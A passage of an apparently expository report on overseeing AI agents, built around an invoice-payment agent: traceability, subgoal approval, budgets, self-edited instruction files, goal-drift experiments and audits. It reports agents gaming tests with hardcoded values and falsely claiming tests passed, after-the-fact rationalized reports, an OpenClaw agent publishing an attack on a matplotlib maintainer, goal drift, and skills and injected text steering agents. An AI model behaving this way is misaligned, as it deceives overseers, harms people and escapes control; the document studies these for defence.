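| R5, only genuine invoices | Avoid fraud | 5, 6 | Five invented false invoices |
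| R6, whom to pay first | None | None | Run on past invoices |
| R7, ask if data is missing | None | None | None |
| No rule | Get the cleaning firm paid | 7 | None |
| No rule | Keep the manager informed | 8 | None |

Coverage is the share of items that have at least one link:

forward coverage = rules with a link ÷ all rules

backward coverage = tool calls with a parent rule ÷ all tool calls

Five of the seven rules have a tool call (71%), six have a test (86%), and six of the eight calls have a parent rule (75%).

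These percentages are less useful than the gaps behind them. R6 has no call because the weekly limit covered both bills, so nothing went wrong. R7 has no call because no data was missing, but it also has no test, because the past invoices all had complete data. Nobody knows whether the agent would stop and ask if data were missing. An engineer can find out by removing the delivery note from a test invoice.

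Call 8 has no parent but is harmless, and the company may want to add a rule that requires it. Call 7 is more worrying. R4 bars the agent from paying the cleaning firm, and no rule requires it to contact suppliers. If a fraudster changed the bank details after breaking into the firm's mailbox, the fraudster will also answer the email. The payment checks couldn't have caught this call because it moved no money.

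A finished matrix also doesn't show the order of events. If the agent had paid for the paper first and fetched the delivery note afterwards, every cell would look the same. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that splits the user's goal into separate requirements and records, at each step, what the agent has committed to on each requirement and what evidence the log contains by then. A payment made too early would appear as a commitment to R5 without evidence.

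The evidence also has to be about the specific item the agent is acting on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may refund a charge only if it has established that the charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible, and that the amount is right. A matching amount on another charge doesn't count, even if the refund turns out to be permitted and succeeds. Similarly, February's delivery note for paper can't support March's bill, so a link should include the invoice number as well as the rule number.

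### Requirements that a running program could consult

Engineers have usually made such links while designing a system and kept them in documents outside it. Around 2010, a group of researchers studying self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself as conditions change, wanted to include these links in the running program. One example of such software ran a network of river sensors that switched between communication technologies depending on battery charge and water depth.

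In *Requirements reflection*, Bencomo, Whittle and colleagues (2010) proposed making requirements available as objects at run time. They noted that earlier monitoring tools had typically generated checks from the requirements, so the program had the checks but not the requirements themselves. Code that blocks payments above 8,000 is this older kind of check if it contains the number but no reference to R2.

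A longer paper by the same group, *Requirements-Aware Systems* (Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010), describes how this might work. The program would hold a model of its goals in memory. The program or a maintainer could look up a goal's subgoals, the component responsible for it, and the assumptions behind it. Changing a goal would change the software's components, and tracing would become "a run-time activity".

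Unpredictable conditions might force the program to sacrifice one requirement to meet another, so the group designed RELAX, a language for stating how far a requirement can be relaxed. In their example, a requirement that smart office devices synchronise every 30 minutes becomes "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes, while critical requirements stay strict. For the invoice agent, R1 could be relaxed to "as close as possible to the due date", but R4 could not be relaxed. Awareness requirements, a related idea, set targets for how well other requirements are met, such as "R1 must succeed for at least 95% of invoices each month".

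The group also wanted programs to explain their behavior. Sawyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which users understood and trusted an adaptive system more when it explained why it had or had not done something. Explanations of hypothetical cases made no difference. A log of tool calls can't show why the agent withheld a payment, because it has no entry for that payment. The invoice agent's log should therefore include an entry that links the unpaid cleaning bill to R4.

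Little of this was built. In 2010 RELAX had a formal definition, based on a logic in which a condition can be partly true, but no program yet monitored relaxed requirements. Igel, Kamsties and colleagues later built a tool that inserted feedback from a running smart device into the device's requirements document, and illustrated it with a case study.

One reason the idea did not spread widely is probably the amount of preparation it required. Engineers had to express the goals in a formal notation, think of alternative ways to meet each one, and connect them to software components. Sawyer and colleagues describe the connection between requirements and components as an urgent open problem. Most programs of the time also followed fixed procedures, so they had little to decide by consulting their requirements.

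Both conditions have changed. A language model can read R1 to R7 as they stand, and an agent chooses its next step many times an hour. But in the 2010 design, engineers defined which components served which goals. When an agent improvises its steps, nobody except the agent itself can define those links in advance.

### When the agent writes its own links

Letting the agent write the links solves an old motivation problem. Gotel and Finkelstein found that the people who had to record the information got little benefit from it and treated it as an optional extra. An agent can add "serves R5" to every call with almost no extra work.

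However, such a link can be a rationalization that fits the action but didn't lead to it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites empirical work showing that agents' plans and stated reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications produced after the fact.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) looked for signs of this in 5,851 real coding sessions by comparing the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports resembled the log when agents followed their plans, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan instead of the log.

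This is what rationalization would look like, but it could also come from a habit of summarising work under the original headings. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show that any particular sentence was false. A smaller manual check did find false statements. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

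An agent has less opportunity to adjust its explanation afterwards if it must give its reason before each action. Sato's declaration form requires this, and also has a field for the approved mission. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, tested a similar requirement on coding agents. Their program blocks a command unless the agent chooses one of seven purposes, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and gives a reason of at least 20 characters. After the command runs, the program compares the declared purpose with the files that actually changed.

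In one experiment, two open-weight models attempted programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and their stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of those. One agent wrote that it was adding a hardcoded table of expected values "to pass the unit tests". The comparison with changed files exposed only three cheats, all of which the stated reasons had already disclosed. It had little chance to catch more because the agents mostly edited code with tools for which the program, not the agent, filled in the purpose.

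The result suggests that agents often state their reasons candidly, even when the reasons look bad. But 90% is probably more than a reviewer would find in practice. The two raters read the reasons for calls that the researchers had already identified as cheating, while a reviewer would have to find those calls among almost 7,000. The agents also faced no consequences for what they wrote. Bobadilla and colleagues didn't test whether agents would stay as candid if a program blocked actions because of the reasons they gave.

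Agents are fairly accurate when they describe finished work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 descriptions of code changes and found that 1.7% badly mismatched the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the scoring method missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample that people had checked. Among 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all, the most common fault was claiming changes the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits.

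A link that covers one tool call is a small claim about a specific event, so it may resemble these descriptions more than it resembles the report on a whole session. That is a reason to collect links for each call separately. However, a description can match an edit perfectly without giving the real reason for it.

### Recovering links afterwards

A company could ask another model, rather than the agent, to work out the links from the log and the record. Researchers have tested this mostly on software, where the model has to find the code files that implement each requirement. They measure recall, the share of true links that the model finds, and precision, the share of its proposed links that are correct.

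In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5 links requirements to code, using three public collections of both. The simplest method gives the model one requirement and all the code. In the debate method, one copy of the model argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides. An older method first selects the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement and shows the model only those.

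| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All the code, one pass | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| All the code, with a debate | 71.0% | 24.5% |
| Only the 20 most similar files | 42.3% | 43.6% |

The first two methods also used prompts that favored false links over missed ones, which explains part of their low precision. With a more cautious prompt, the one-pass method found 50.4% of the links at a precision of 43.5%. On the medical collection, the one-pass method proposed 2,119 links to find 245 of the 286 true ones, so a reviewer would have to reject almost nine in ten.

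Selecting files by similarity misses code that uses different words from the requirement. For example, six files implement a requirement describing how a tourist leaves feedback on a site, but existing similarity-based methods could find only the two with similar vocabulary.

The invoice agent's links should be easier to recover because they make up a larger share of the possible pairs. In the matrix above, 10 of the 56 pairs of a rule and a call (18%) are links, compared with only 1% to 5% of pairs in the three collections. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models may be more accurate. But even a modest error rate would produce many errors, since 10,000 tool calls and seven rules make 70,000 pairs.

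Tracing a requirement to what came before the record needs a different kind of search. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 search developers' discussions about the programming language Rust for messages related to nine project goals. With the better of two prompts, 73% of each model's top five results for a goal were correct. For the more concrete issues that implement those goals, GPT-5.5 reached 91%. Nobody knows how many links the models missed, because no complete list exists. People rated the models' explanations at about 4 out of 5, but Dąbrowski and colleagues recommend treating them as "supporting evidence rather than authoritative rationale". A model could similarly search the finance department's emails for the origin of the 30 days in R4, and the director could then ask the person it found.

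*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that all recovery methods work retrospectively, and proposes making links part of the code's structure. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a dedicated agent writes the links while other agents turn requirements into a system model. All three language models tested exactly reproduced an expert's 18 links to the system's behaviour, but for links to concepts they scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Two of the models left a third of the requirements without a link to any behaviour, and 27% of the other model's behaviour links pointed to something that didn't exist. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) also reports such "phantom" links, which ordinary code can catch by checking that each target exists.

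The company can avoid most of these errors by having its own programs write the links. When the payment system tests call 6 against R2, it can log "R2, version 1.1, passed", which records a check that took place. An engineer can also decide in advance that a lookup of bank details serves R4, although that link will be wrong if the agent looks them up for another purpose. The agent would then have to supply reasons only for calls 7 and 8 that day, and a person could read both reasons in a minute.

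### Why an action happened, and whether the rule was right

The director can see from the version history who raised the limit in R2, when and why. The trace links connect that decision to the payments it allowed, such as the €6,200 paper bill, which version 1.0 would have left to the manager. If somebody later proposes lowering the limit, the director can use the links to list every payment that depended on the higher one.

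A traceability link shows which rule an action served, or which rule the agent said it served, but not what made the model choose that action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found that none of the systems it compared explains how evidence, tools, memory and messages jointly shape what an agent does.

Complete links also don't show that the rules are right. Armesto and Kolb accept the same limit for their own records, in which "authorized" means only that an explicit policy permits the action. When the agent pays the duplicate paper bill on Thursday, the company loses €6,200, even though the log can accurately link the payment to R1, R2, R3, R4 and R5, giving it full backward coverage.

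The links can still help someone notice the loss if they include the delivery note. When the log is sorted by delivery note, two payments appear for one delivery. The finance manager would recognise this as a mistake, but a program that looks only for broken rules or missing links would miss it.

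## When agents set and revise their own subgoals

The invoice agent emailed the cleaning firm because it had set itself the subgoal of getting the firm paid, which no rule in the record called for. The company could prevent this by allowing only steps that someone had approved in advance, but the agent would then fail whenever a step went wrong or a new fact turned up. If the agent is allowed to change its subgoals, the company needs a way to tell a new plan from a new objective.

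### Why an agent needs room to change its plan

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) recounts a scenario based on a real incident with Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997. Mission control had sent it a sequence of commands for the day: back up to a rock named Soufflé, place an instrument on it, take measurements, and drive to another rock. The rover stopped in the wrong position, so the instrument collected no useful data, and the rover could not visit that rock again. If it had been free to add a subgoal such as "try the approach again", it might have obtained the measurements.

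Asking for permission would have been slow, because a message to Mars and its reply take between 8 and 42 minutes and the link is available only a few times a day. The finance manager is easier to reach, but the agent would still have to wait for an answer when the manager is in a meeting or on holiday.

Paying invoices also involves surprises. A delivery note may be missing, the bank's system may be down, or a supplier may send a credit note that reduces a bill, and each needs a different next step. In the AgentLure tests described earlier, the defence that held agents to a plan made in advance blocked more than half of the legitimate work.

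### How earlier agents managed their goals

Long before language models, researchers built agents that stored their goals as explicit objects. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have beliefs about the world, desires for how it should be, and intentions, which are the aims they have committed to. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who formalised the design in 1991, described three degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent gives up an intention once it has succeeded or the intention is no longer among its goals.

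The invoice agent should be single-minded about its objective, because deciding to drop the goal of paying suppliers would mean overruling the company. It can be open-minded about subgoals. For example, once the manager has phoned the cleaning firm, the agent has no reason to keep trying to confirm the firm's account.

Harland and colleagues give goals a life cycle. A goal starts as pending and becomes active when the agent begins work on it. An achievement goal has a condition for success and another for failure. A rover's goal of exploring the rock Soufflé, for instance, applies from dawn, succeeds when the rover has done so, and fails if dusk comes first. The agent drops a goal that has succeeded or failed. It may also drop one that it no longer needs or that gets in the way of something more important.

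A maintenance goal keeps a condition true. In their example, the rover's battery must stay at or above 10%. If the charge falls below that, the rover adopts a new goal of recharging to 30%. If it predicts such a fall, it charges to 60% beforehand. R3, the invoice agent's weekly limit, is a maintenance goal of the preventive kind, because the agent has to act before a payment breaks the limit.

The life cycle also distinguishes dropping a goal from aborting or suspending it. When an agent drops a goal, it discards the goal and its plans at once. When it aborts a goal, it first cleans up, for example by telling mission control that an experiment is off. When it suspends a goal, it stops the plans but keeps the goal, and when it resumes the goal, it has to check whether the old plans still work.

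These differences matter for payments. If the invoice agent schedules a transfer and then drops the goal behind it, the bank may still send the money. Aborting the goal would include cancelling the transfer. If the agent suspends a payment for a week, it has to recheck the supplier's bank details and the weekly total before paying.

Harland and colleagues define what happens once an agent decides to suspend a goal, but not how it makes that decision. Goal reasoning, a field that David Aha and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory helped develop, covers how agents make such decisions. A goal-reasoning agent compares what it observes with what it expected, looks for an explanation of any difference, and may replace its current goal in response. The rover in Harland and colleagues' scenario does something similar when it notices a green rock and suspends an experiment to investigate.

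In these systems, designers wrote the goals in a formal language, and in Harland and colleagues' design they also fixed the recovery goals in advance. A language-model agent writes new subgoals in natural language. The company can't list them all beforehand, so it needs a test that works on subgoals nobody foresaw.

### A rule for changes that need no approval

An agent can adopt or revise a subgoal without new approval if the subgoal meets five conditions:

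1. **Actions:** it permits nothing that its parent goal bars.
2. **Constraints:** it keeps every constraint of its parent.
3. **Budget:** amount spent + amount reserved + amount of the new subgoal ≤ limit.
4. **Expiry:** it ends no later than its parent.
5. **Purpose:** it serves its parent.

If the agent's software stores each subgoal as a small record with its tools, rule numbers, amount and end date, ordinary code can test everything about the subgoal except its purpose. The subgoal should cite R2 by number and not restate it, because rewording can change what the rule allows. For example, if the agent rewrote R2 as "at most €8,000 per payment", it could pay a €9,400 invoice in two parts of €4,700.

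The conditions on actions, constraints and expiry hold across any number of levels, because if every subgoal is at least as restricted as its parent, none can be less restricted than the objective. Budgets are different because several subgoals can each stay within a limit but exceed it together.

Suppose that on Monday 8 March 2027 the agent divides the week's invoices among three sub-agents. Every invoice is below the €8,000 limit in R2, and each sub-agent's total is well below the €40,000 weekly limit in R3.

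| Subgoal | Amount | Reserved so far | Total if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for materials | €18,000 | €0 | €18,000 | Accept |
| Pay for transport | €14,000 | €18,000 | €32,000 | Accept |
| Pay for services | €12,000 | €32,000 | €44,000 | Refuse |

A check that compared each amount only with the limit would have accepted all three. Since €8,000 remains, the agent can submit a smaller subgoal for services. The four services bills are for €4,500, €3,500, €2,500 and €1,500. If R6, the rule on whom to pay first, puts them in that order, the sub-agent pays the first two.

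On Wednesday the materials sub-agent finds that one supplier has new bank details, so it can't pay that supplier's €2,500 bill. It releases the money, and the services sub-agent can then pay its own €2,500 bill, which brings the week's total to exactly €40,000. The €1,500 bill waits until Monday.

Schrock uses the same budget test for signed plans and requires the program to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise the sub-agents for transport and services could both read the total at €18,000, each find enough money left, and together take the total to €44,000.

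Replanning can also let an agent exceed its budget. In Schrock's design, a new version of the plan has to keep the same objective, but the spending counted against its budgets restarts at zero. If the agent has spent €30,000 by Wednesday and the authorizer signs a revised plan with the usual €40,000 limit, the week's spending could reach €70,000. To prevent this, the authorizer has to lower the new limit to €10,000, or the payment system has to track the weekly total separately from the plan.

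Some useful subgoals fail the test. On Thursday 11 March, a packaging supplier offers 3% off a €6,000 invoice if the company pays by the following Monday. Taking the discount would save €180, but the invoice isn't due until 31 March and R1 covers only invoices due within 7 days, so paying early requires a scope expansion.

The agent should file a change request, carry on with the other invoices, and let the offer lapse if the finance director hasn't answered by Monday. It shouldn't decide for itself that an offer ending on Monday makes the invoice "due" on Monday. If such offers are common, the director could approve a predetermined change plan for discounts up to a certain amount.

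### Judging whether a subgoal still serves its parent

An agent can spend a long time on a subgoal that breaks no rule but no longer helps. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one of its examples, a search agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more about the same film. In another, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting good ones because its own role is to accept only answers that are beyond doubt.

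Researchers trained a model to watch other agents and intervene when they drift. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the untrained model raised scores by 1.84 points and the trained one by 6.66, with about one intervention per task. In a system of five cooperating agents, the untrained model lowered scores, while the trained one raised them by 5.34 points. A company therefore shouldn't assume that any capable model can supervise subgoals well without being trained to do so.

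The gains don't measure drift directly. A second model that comments on the work may also help answer the question. Training relied on tasks that a program can score. R6 would be hard to score this way because nobody has a list of correct answers for which supplier a delay would hurt most.

The judge should compare a subgoal with both the objective and its immediate parent. An agent told to pay suppliers might decide to keep them satisfied, then to answer their complaints quickly, and then to build a system for sorting complaints. Each step plausibly serves the one before, but the last has little to do with paying invoices. If each step has a 95% chance of being sound and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are sound is 0.95³, or about 86%.

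### Passing subgoals to sub-agents

A sub-agent's work has to pass the same tests, and the tests have to use shared totals. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* (2026), a companion to the OAuth Mission design, proposes caps on the money, calls and time a whole task may use. A program reserves or charges each amount before the action, as in the budget test above. Raising a cap, like any other expansion of a Mission, requires a new approval and a new Mission.

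Several sub-agents may reach a limit at the same time and request expansions. *Mission-Bound OAuth Extensions* has the server merge identical requests. The server normally handles different requests one at a time, so that each builds on the last approved version. It rejects a request that conflicts with one already under review, for example if one sub-agent requests that a task be confined to the United States and another requests that it be confined to the EU. Without these rules, two approvals could leave two Missions in force with different limits.

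The company can let sub-agents continue under their existing permissions while a request is pending, so that the discount request doesn't delay other invoices.

The proposal also suggests limiting delegation to three or four levels when tokens list every agent in the chain, because longer lists can exceed the 8 to 16 kilobytes that many web servers accept in a request's header. Deeper chains are possible if the server stores the list. The company may want a stricter limit anyway, since agents in the delegation experiments described earlier overstepped the user's limits more often in three-level hierarchies.

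### Freeze, log or approve

The company can choose among four policies for changes to subgoals. To compare them, suppose the invoice agent revises its subgoals 25 times a week and one of those revisions is a scope expansion. Suppose also that a reviewer takes two hours, on average, to get to a request and three minutes to judge it.

| Policy | Requests a week | Reviewer's time | Waiting time | Main weakness |
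|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the objective and leave the plan free | 0 | None | None | Refuses every expansion, even a good one |
| Same, and log every revision | 0 | Reading the log | None | Finds a bad subgoal only afterwards |
| Approve only expansions | 1 | 3 minutes | 2 hours | Misses subgoals that are permitted but pointless |
| Approve every revision | 25 | 75 minutes | 50 hours | Stalls the agent and tires the reviewer |

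Fifty hours of waiting is longer than a working week, although the waits would overlap if the agent had other work to do. The 75 minutes would use about a fifth of the six hours a week the agent saves.

SIEVE, a system by Liang and colleagues that compares actions with a graph of expected steps, lets the agent depart from the graph, but adds a departure to it only after a model approves the action or the user confirms it. Untrusted content can't edit the graph directly, so a supplier's message about a new account can prompt the agent to propose a different step but can't add that step itself.

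In one test, agents completed 86.47% of tasks under attack when SIEVE updated the graph, and 84.19% when the graph stayed fixed and the agents could still read the history. This gain of about two points is modest, and the updated graph's record of approved departures may be more useful to a company. Outside text can still influence the model that gives approval. On AgentLure, attackers who knew SIEVE's scoring rule raised their success rate from 5.9% to 7.5%.

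For the invoice agent, the best choice is probably to log every revision and require approval only for expansions. If the agent stalls, payments will be late and suppliers will soon complain. A subgoal that has replaced the objective can go unnoticed for longer because each action is permitted, so someone should read a sample of the log. This much freedom is acceptable only because the agent's limits are tight. It can't spend more than €40,000 a week, whatever subgoals it adopts. An agent that may publish text or delete files can do serious harm within its approved scope, so its operator may need to approve each of those actions.

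### Agents that edit their own instructions

These policies assume that the agent can't rewrite its objective, but some agents can edit the files that contain their standing instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the files that OpenClaw, the open-source assistant in the inbox incident, loads into its context. AGENTS.md contains operating rules and priorities, SOUL.md describes the agent's persona and boundaries, and MEMORY.md holds its long-term notes. HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist for periodic tasks, but the software loads it on every turn. By default, OpenClaw cuts off any file after 20,000 characters, so an instruction can disappear from context just because the file has grown.

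OpenClaw agents can also change what they are able to do by installing skills (packages of instructions and tools) from a marketplace or modifying their own code (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). The test on a subgoal's actions therefore has to use the list that a person approved. If it used the agent's current tools, the agent could pass by installing another one.

An edit to a standing instruction can affect an agent for longer than a bad subgoal, because it has no parent goal and no expiry date. Suppose the invoice agent temporarily decides to answer suppliers within the hour and writes this into AGENTS.md. In the next session, it reads that sentence alongside the company's own rules, with nothing to show that the measure was temporary.

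Outsiders can gain lasting influence over an agent by getting it to edit its own files. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how OpenClaw agents join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The user installs a skill, which tells the agent to add an entry to HEARTBEAT.md. From then on, the agent fetches a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows the instructions in it. Whoever runs the server can change those instructions at any time, without the agent having to edit HEARTBEAT.md again.

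A hash of HEARTBEAT.md would not reveal such a change, because the local file stays the same. The company would have to ban standing instructions that point to outside text, or keep an approved copy of that text and have the agent read only the copy. Either measure would extend SIEVE's rule from the plan to the instruction files.

An agent can still help improve its instructions if it can write only to a draft. A program would record which account changed each line and test the draft on past invoices. The live agent would load only versions that someone had released. If results got worse, an engineer could restore the previous version and the memory file from the same date.

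The company might let the agent add facts to its memory freely but require approval for rules. The agent could then store "the warehouse closes at four" on its own, but would need approval to store "ignore missing delivery notes from this supplier". This distinction is hard to enforce, because "this supplier's delivery notes always arrive late" is stated as a fact but could lead the agent to make the same mistake.

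### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Version histories matter most when someone later has to trace where an instruction came from. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. An attack on him of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces parts of the operator's statement and the full text of the agent's SOUL.md.

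According to the statement, the operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator told it to blog frequently and to create and manage its own scheduled reminders. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the post appeared.

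The evidence on who wrote what is uneven.

| Instruction | Probable source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fix bugs, blog often, manage reminders | Operator | The operator's own statement |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Operator | The spelling mistake suggests a human writer |
| "Don't stand down" | Unknown | The operator doesn't know when this line appeared or changed |
| "Champion Free Speech" | Disputed | The operator doesn't know when it appeared, but the next sentence misspells "amendment" |
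| "This file is yours to evolve" | Probably OpenClaw's template | The default file also tells agents to update it |

Many other lines resemble typical AI writing, which suggests that the agent edited the file or that the operator had a model draft it. The agent's own account of the file doesn't settle which: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The agent published a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's, except that the last several lines are missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. This would also make it harder to tell which model made a given edit.

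Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. He thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of SOUL.md and the agent changed or added others. These are personal estimates that rest partly on a statement nobody has been able to verify.

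The best independent evidence is the record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code. Shambaugh's earlier post under the same title shows that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. One person would find this hard to do by hand. But the pattern can't show whether the operator had told the agent beforehand to retaliate against people who rejected its work.

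Shambaugh asked for the history of SOUL.md, which could have shown when each line appeared. SOUL.md included an instruction for the agent to inform the user of any changes, but the record still depended on the agent's messages and the operator's memory. A program that saved every version would have provided a record without relying on either. The agent and the operator would also have needed separate accounts so that their edits could be told apart.

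Shambaugh argues that whether the agent or the operator wrote the combative lines matters little to the rest of the world, because targeted harassment has become easy either way. It matters more for prevention. If the agent added the lines, blocking its write access to SOUL.md would have kept them out. If the operator wrote them, an approval procedure would not have helped, because the operator would have approved their own words. Requiring a person to read each post before publication could have worked in both cases, but this operator had told the agent not to ask.

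The rule for subgoals wouldn't have stopped the attack either. The operator had given the agent permission to blog and, as far as anyone knows, no budget or deadline. Pressuring a maintainer serves the aim of getting code accepted, if that aim has no other limits. The relevant constraint in SOUL.md was "Don't be an asshole", which code can't test, and the same file contained instructions to push back and not let people intimidate the agent. A subgoal can inherit only its parent's limits, so the operator would have needed to write a specific limit, such as a ban on posts about named people.

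## Auditing whether the recorded objective is the one pursued

A complete version history of SOUL.md would have shown who added "Don't stand down", but not whether that line led the agent to attack Shambaugh. At the end of a quarter, the invoice agent's company likewise needs to know whether the agent ran on the text that the finance director approved, and whether it did what that text says to do. Configuration management has a separate audit for each question. A physical configuration audit compares the item as built with its approved documents, and a functional configuration audit tests whether the item performs as its specification requires.

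The physical audit of an agent's objective consists mostly of comparing hashes. The program that runs the agent logs a hash of the record and the prompt whenever it calls the model, and an auditor compares these with the hashes in the release manifest. The program has to hash the text it actually sends, because a stored copy can differ from the one in use, as Grok's published prompts could. If every hash matches, the agent ran on the approved text. It may still have ignored that text, so the functional audit needs evidence about behaviour.

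### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Experiments on goal drift give some idea of how far an agent's behaviour can depart from its recorded objective while the text stays unchanged. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent read news and messages, then bought or sold shares. Every share fitted either the assigned goal or a competing one, such as profit, so the researchers could score the trades without asking the agent about its motives.

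Their main score compares purchases under test conditions with purchases in an undisturbed run:

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal, undisturbed − the same share in the test

If an agent spends 80% of its budget on suitable shares when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its drift score is 0.2. A second score measures the unsuitable shares the agent kept when it should have sold them.

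The pressure came from unhappy investors' emails and news of rivals' success, none of which contained an instruction to change the goal. Emails that appealed to the agent's helpfulness caused more drift than blunt demands. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models' drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for maximising profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", removed nearly all of this drift.

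Drift returned when the agent had to pursue a different goal first. The prompt instructed the agent to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to cut emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes kept a few it should have sold.

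All four models drifted more by failing to sell than by buying. An auditor who reads only a log of actions could miss this, because a sale that never happened leaves no entry. The invoice agent could likewise fail to pay a bill it should have paid, so the auditor also needs the list of approved invoices.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction doesn't explain much of it. When they filled the history with nonsense replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

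### Newer models and inherited drift

The earlier finding that every model drifts under pressure no longer held when Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) ran the simulation with newer models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. The prompt was even more explicit than the forceful one in the earlier experiment, so better wording may explain part of the improvement.

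Some of these models did drift when they took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o-mini managed the fund for 30 quarters and drifted, and then another model continued from the same history for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. Models that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

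When the history also included a 32-quarter first phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited, so the earlier finding about inaction still held for these models.

Inheritance also depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritize by medical need instead. When models took over a queue that had drifted from this rule, most corrected it. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

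Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. But many companies switch to a new model mid-job, or let a cheap model start work that a better one finishes. If the invoice agent's company changes models, the new one should start from the approved record and a clean list of unpaid invoices, not from the old agent's history.

A short test of obedience was a poor guide to how models behaved over a long job, so it may not be able to replace long simulations in an audit. Menon and colleagues ran such a test by adding a user message that contradicted the goal in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B usually kept to the system prompt, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted drift better in several of the other tests, even though it usually followed the user.

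In another of their experiments, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers edited the system prompt, without announcing it, to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. A hash check after the edit would have confirmed that the new text was in place, even for the models that kept pursuing profit. The result also supports the company's decision to restart unfinished jobs when version 1.1 took effect, since a fresh session has no old pattern to copy.

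### An audit of the invoice agent

Suppose that an internal auditor, who neither wrote nor approved the record, reviews the first quarter of 2027 in April. The audit could have five steps:

1. Pick runs at random from the whole quarter, and add some unusual ones, such as weeks when the weekly limit forced a choice.
2. Verify that each run used the version in force on that day, with a valid signature and the prompt and model from the manifest.
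3. Replay a sample of decisions.
4. Compare the log with the bank statement and the list of approved invoices, and look for gaps.
5. Change one item in a test copy of the record and see whether the agent's behaviour follows.

The auditor should choose the runs, because the finance manager may prefer to show the ones without problems. In the second step, a payment made on 16 February under version 1.0 is a finding even if the amount was correct, because version 1.1 had replaced version 1.0 on 15 February.

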